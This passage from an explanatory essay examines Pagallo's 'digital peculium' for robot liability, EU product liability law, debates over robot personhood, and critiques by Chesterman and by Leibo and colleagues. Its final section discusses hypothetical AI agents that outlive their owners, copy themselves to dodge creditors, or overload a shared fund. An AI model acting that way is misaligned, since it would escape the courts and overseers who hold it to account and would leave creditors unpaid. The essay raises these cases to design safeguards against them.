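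One limit of the model is that it assumes a human has at least some control over the robot, even if only by maintaining it or responding to its warnings. In a fully autonomous taxi, the passenger's care would matter much less and the manufacturer's research much more. Another limit is that the threat of liability does not affect a manufacturer that has gone out of business. Guerra and colleagues suggest inspections to take its old robots out of use, but anyone those robots had already injured would still need a fund or an insurer to pay them. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) restates the proposal in a handbook that Pagallo co-edited.

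### What EU law now provides

The European Union has also moved towards manufacturer liability, though not as far. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. It entered into force in December 2024 but applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before then.

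In 2018 Pagallo thought it was far from clear whether a robot's ability to learn could count as a defect. The new directive requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether the product is defective. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

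Victims still have to prove the defect, their injury and the causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the link or both once the victim has shown them to be likely. This would help someone in the position of Roland Mracek, who lost his case over the surgical robot because he had no expert report. It would not help someone injured by a robot that had no defect, though Guerra and colleagues would make the manufacturer pay in that case too.

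In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. Neither text provided for a fund attached to a robot.

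Each member state therefore still largely decides the liability of owners and users. A national parliament could cap what Rosey's owner owes to an injured visitor. But it could not adopt the robot-only version in full, because the Product Liability Directive forbids national laws from excluding or limiting a manufacturer's liability to the victim of a defective product.

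## Does the proposal make robots legal persons, and how did Pagallo's view develop?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. In April 2018 experts in AI and robotics rejected the idea in an open letter. They argued that the new status could not be modelled on a human being, a legal entity such as a company, or a trust, in which some people manage property for the benefit of others. They also argued that giving robots human rights would contradict European human rights law. The Commission's plans for AI, published on 25 April, did not mention electronic persons.

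Pagallo replied to both sides of the debate in his two 2018 articles, *Apples, oranges, robots* and *Vital, Sophia, and Co*. He argues that the debate had confused legal personhood with legal agenthood, his term for the ability to do business with legal effect. The distinction matters for his proposal because a fund that pays a robot's debts looks like a step towards the status Parliament had in mind.

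### Three legal statuses

Pagallo distinguishes three positions that a robot could have in civil law:

| Status | What it involves | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal person | It has rights and duties of its own | Humans, corporations |
| Accountable agent | It can create rights and obligations without being a legal person | Roman slaves in business |
| Source of others' liability | Someone else answers for the harm it does | Animals, defective products |

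Pagallo's modern example of an accountable agent without legal personhood is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades before it became a legal person. He also thinks it may make sense to give machines roles in management, and mentions two cases. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge appointed Vital, a system that predicted good investments, to its board. In 2016 the Finnish company Tieto made an expert system called Alicia T. a voting member of a management team. He is much less impressed by Saudi Arabia's decision in 2017 to give citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and compares it to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator.

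### Apples and oranges

Pagallo compares agenthood to an apple and personhood to an orange, and rejects four arguments that mix them up:

1. *If robots are agents, they are already persons.* Parliament's resolution left it unclear whether an electronic person would be a full legal person or only something that answers for its contracts. Pagallo replies that Roman slaves and the early EU were agents without being persons.
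2. *If robots are agents, they ought to be persons.* Chopra and White suggest that personhood would avoid uncomfortable parallels with slavery. Pagallo replies that agenthood serves efficient business and has nothing to do with a robot's dignity. Anyone who wants full personhood for robots must first show that they have the qualities that justify it in humans, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer.
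3. *If robots are agents, they should be persons in the way corporations are.* Pagallo replies that registries, insurance or a peculium could make robots accountable without this step. He adds that corporate personhood varies, and that most companies in the EU have no right to privacy or free speech.
4. *If nobody can hold robots to account, they cannot be persons.* Pagallo replies that children and people with severe mental illness are legal persons whatever they can answer for, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand.

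The last reply is right about the concept of a person, but it does little to support Parliament's proposal. New Zealand made the river a person to protect it, whereas Parliament wanted electronic persons to pay for damage, which they could not do without money.

### Liability shields and empty accounts

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against robot personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). According to Pagallo, they think the moral interests that personhood might protect are too doubtful to justify endangering people's legal rights. They describe two kinds of abuse.

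One risk is that people could use robots to avoid liability. The authors cite the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. A company could likewise let a robot run up debts and then tell the creditors to sue the robot.

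The other abuse is that nobody could hold a robot with an empty account responsible. The law could require its makers to fund the account, but the money could leave as easily as it came in. The robot would also need someone to represent it in court.

Pagallo accepts that people might use robots as shields against liability, but he points out that wrongdoers can also escape when robots are not persons. If many people and programs contribute to an accident, a court may be unable to determine who was at fault. Some countries have faced a similar problem with large companies and responded with new forms of corporate criminal liability, such as adding together what different employees knew. A fund could pay the victim even if the court never found the culprit. Pagallo treats the risk that a robot's account may be empty as an empirical problem to be addressed through registries, insurance, funds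 and trials.

This answers only part of the objection. A registry can identify a robot and its owner, but it adds no money unless it collects premiums, as Karnow's would. Insurance adds money only up to the policy's limit. Trials could show how often funds run out, but who should bear the loss then is a question of fairness.

The distinction between agents and persons does not protect creditors either, since a fund can also run out under the capped version. Suppose a robot with a fund of 10,000 euros pays 8,000 to one supplier and then incurs a debt of 8,000 to another. The second supplier gets only 2,000, and the owner owes nothing more, even though the robot is not a legal person. Making owners refill the fund, or suspending robots whose funds fall below a minimum, would protect later creditors, but the second supplier would still lose 6,000 euros unless an insurer paid or the owner's liability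 went beyond the cap.

### Is the robot-only version a form of personhood?

In 2011 Pagallo wrote that a peculium could work whether or not people regarded robots as legal persons. That is true of the capped version, in which the owner, not the robot, owes the debt.

It is harder to deny that robots become legal persons if only the robot is liable. Pagallo likened this version of the proposal to artificial persons in *The Laws of Robots*. If the law releases every human and company, the robot alone owes the debt, and by Pagallo's definition, anything with duties of its own is a legal person. The money must also stop belonging to the owner, or creditors would be taking her property for a debt she does not owe. In Roman law, by contrast, the master remained both the debtor and the owner of the fund.

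A legislature could avoid the word "person" by letting creditors claim against the fund and appointing an administrator to defend it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar device in maritime law. When a shipowner is out of reach, a claimant can sue the ship, and a court can seize it and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues describe this as treating the ship as a person, although nobody thinks it is conscious or has dignity. The robot-only version would make robots persons in the same limited sense, with debts and assets but no other rights.

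In the 2018 articles, Pagallo offers the peculium as an alternative to personhood without saying which version he means. He also says that accountable agents may create rights and obligations "in their own interest", and an agent that did so with its own money would be very close to a legal person. His claim that the fund does not require personhood is therefore convincing only for the capped version.

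### From a proposal to an experiment

In 2013 Pagallo presented the digital peculium as a sounder approach to robots' contracts than strict liability. By 2018 he treated it as one option among several. He recommends that lawmakers drop the idea of full personhood for robots for the medium term, consider new forms of accountability such as the peculium, and test them. He adds that he is not suggesting the adoption of "any Roman solution".

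Pagallo rejects full personhood for robots because current robots are not self-conscious, have no human-like intentions and do not suffer. He does not rule it out for ever, and he accepts the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's 1992 argument that nobody can exclude robot personhood on conceptual grounds alone. But he thinks other matters, such as the use of robots on the battlefield, are more urgent.

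The case for testing goes back to Pagallo's *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), which describes a vicious circle in which strict liability discourages the use of robots, and without use there is no accident data for setting premiums or the size of a fund. To break the circle, Pagallo draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, some of which govern how primary rules can change. For example, a law that makes owners pay for their robots' contracts is a primary rule, while a law that lets one city suspend it for five years is a secondary rule. Pagallo wants to use secondary rules to find out which primary rules work.

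Pagallo's model is Japan, which sets up special zones, called Tokku, where companies can test robots among ordinary people under relaxed rules. The government approved the first in November 2003, covering Fukuoka prefecture and the city of Kitakyushu. The zones have since dealt with road traffic, radio law, privacy, safety governance and tax. Pagallo also mentions competition between American states. Nevada authorised driverless cars on public roads in 2011, and by February 2018 twenty-one states and the District of Columbia had laws on them. He concedes that manufacturers may follow the strictest state's rules, and that differences between states can cause confusion.

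These examples show that governments can relax the rules for robots in a limited area, but not that a fund works, because Pagallo's list of subjects for the Tokku zones does not include a cap on what owners owe. A useful trial would have to compare robots that had funds with robots whose owners were fully liable, and count both unpaid claims and robot users.

Even a careful trial could miss the losses that matter most. Suppose that each year one trading robot in 10,000 runs up a ruinous debt. A trial of 100 robots over five years would have only about a one in twenty chance of including such a case, so a fund that was far too small could look ample. The trial would also expose strangers to robots whose owners had limited liability, so the government running it would need to guarantee compensation for anyone the robots injured.

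### The objection to borrowing from slave law

Pagallo later edited a Cambridge handbook on the law of human-robot interaction (2024) with Woodrow Barfield and Yueh-Hsuan Weng. One contributor, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, wrote about legal personality for robots and has since criticised the peculium itself, partly for its origin in slavery.

Pagallo wrote in 2011 that comparing robots to Roman slaves does not mean we should treat robots as modern slaves. He suggested that robots might even deserve protection as "moral patients", things that people can wrong, and that an owner who destroyed a robot companion without good reason might face prosecution. This view comes from information ethics, which counts damage to the information in the world as an evil. It answers a worry about the treatment of robots, but the more serious objection is that rules that helped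 Roman masters profit from the people they enslaved may not be a fit model for anything.

In *Back to (for) the Future* (2021), the Roman law scholar Deibel says that slavery was and is immoral and that she does not want to revive Roman institutions. She studies them to see how a legal system could treat someone as both a person and a thing when its economy required it.

Her account also shows a limit of the comparison. A slave's promise created a natural obligation, which no court would enforce, but once somebody had paid the debt, nobody could claim the money back. Deibel also links a slave's responsibility for his own wrongs to his ability to tell right from wrong. The status that Pagallo takes as a precedent for robots therefore depended partly on slaves being human. A robot cannot tell right from wrong, and it will not later become a free person whom a victim could sue.

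### Why not use a company?

Chesterman's objection in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is largely practical. He argues that the case for the peculium rests on its usefulness, and that legislatures can already create similar structures. He says long-discarded laws associated with slavery are "not the strongest case" for doing so. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm. If AI systems needed corporate structures, he thinks any limit on liability should be transparent and subject to the rules that already bind companies. One of these rules lets courts "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay when they have used a company for fraud or injustice.

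In the i-Jeeves example, a company would work much like the fund. The professor could form a company with 10,000 euros of capital and have the assistant book in its name. If the bill came to 14,000 euros, the hotel would recover 10,000, as it does under the capped version. Unlike with the fund, the professor could check and approve bookings without normally becoming personally liable, because the company would be the customer. But a company costs money to set up and run, which may not be worthwhile for a household robot. A cautious hotel might also ask for her personal guarantee, as lenders often do with small companies.

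The financial security that Chesterman prefers guarantees creditors a minimum but, unlike a peculium, does not cap the owner's liability. If the professor had to deposit 10,000 euros but her liability had no cap, the hotel could take the deposit and claim the other 4,000 from her. Counterparties would keep the assurance that Pagallo wanted for them, but owners would lose their protection against ruin.

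### Agents without owners and agents that copy themselves

Leibo and colleagues are more willing to speak of AI persons than Pagallo or Chesterman. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. For example, a society could sanction an AI agent without giving it a vote. On this view, whether a robot with a fund is an agent or a person matters less than which rights and duties the law gives it.

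They consider the digital peculium for agents whose owners can be found. The law could require such an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. They compare this to escrow, in which a third party holds money until it is due. Like Chesterman's financial security, the digital peculium requires money to be set aside. They do not say whether the owner's liability should be limited to that amount.

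Leibo and colleagues are more concerned about agents with no owner to sue. A program might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running after its owner dies, or the owner might hide behind shell companies. Under the capped version, claimants would have no debtor to pursue in such cases, although money already set aside could still pay claims. Leibo and colleagues would let a court act against the agent itself by seizing its operating capital or stopping its software. They also cite an argument that the threat of sanctions could deter AI agents with property because they have something to lose. The threat would work only if an agent's training or instructions led it to protect its balance.

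To sanction an agent, a court must also be able to identify it. People cannot easily change their bodies or their social ties, but a program might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", whose owners abandon its debts and start again under another name. An agent that copied itself could leave its creditors with only what remained in the old fund.

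Copies could also overload a fund without intending to cheat. If 100 copies of an agent each showed the same 10,000-euro fund to a different seller, they could run up debts of a million euros against it. Izumo avoids the problem by allowing funds only for distinct physical machines. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent identities, deposits that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules, and checks by the companies that supply the AI models. Those companies could refuse to serve an agent without valid credentials. A court could then revoke an agent's registration and with it the right to trade. For the fund to be reliable, the register would also have to set aside money for each copy's unfinished deals. Katz expected that record to be the hardest part of his scheme even with one agent at a time.
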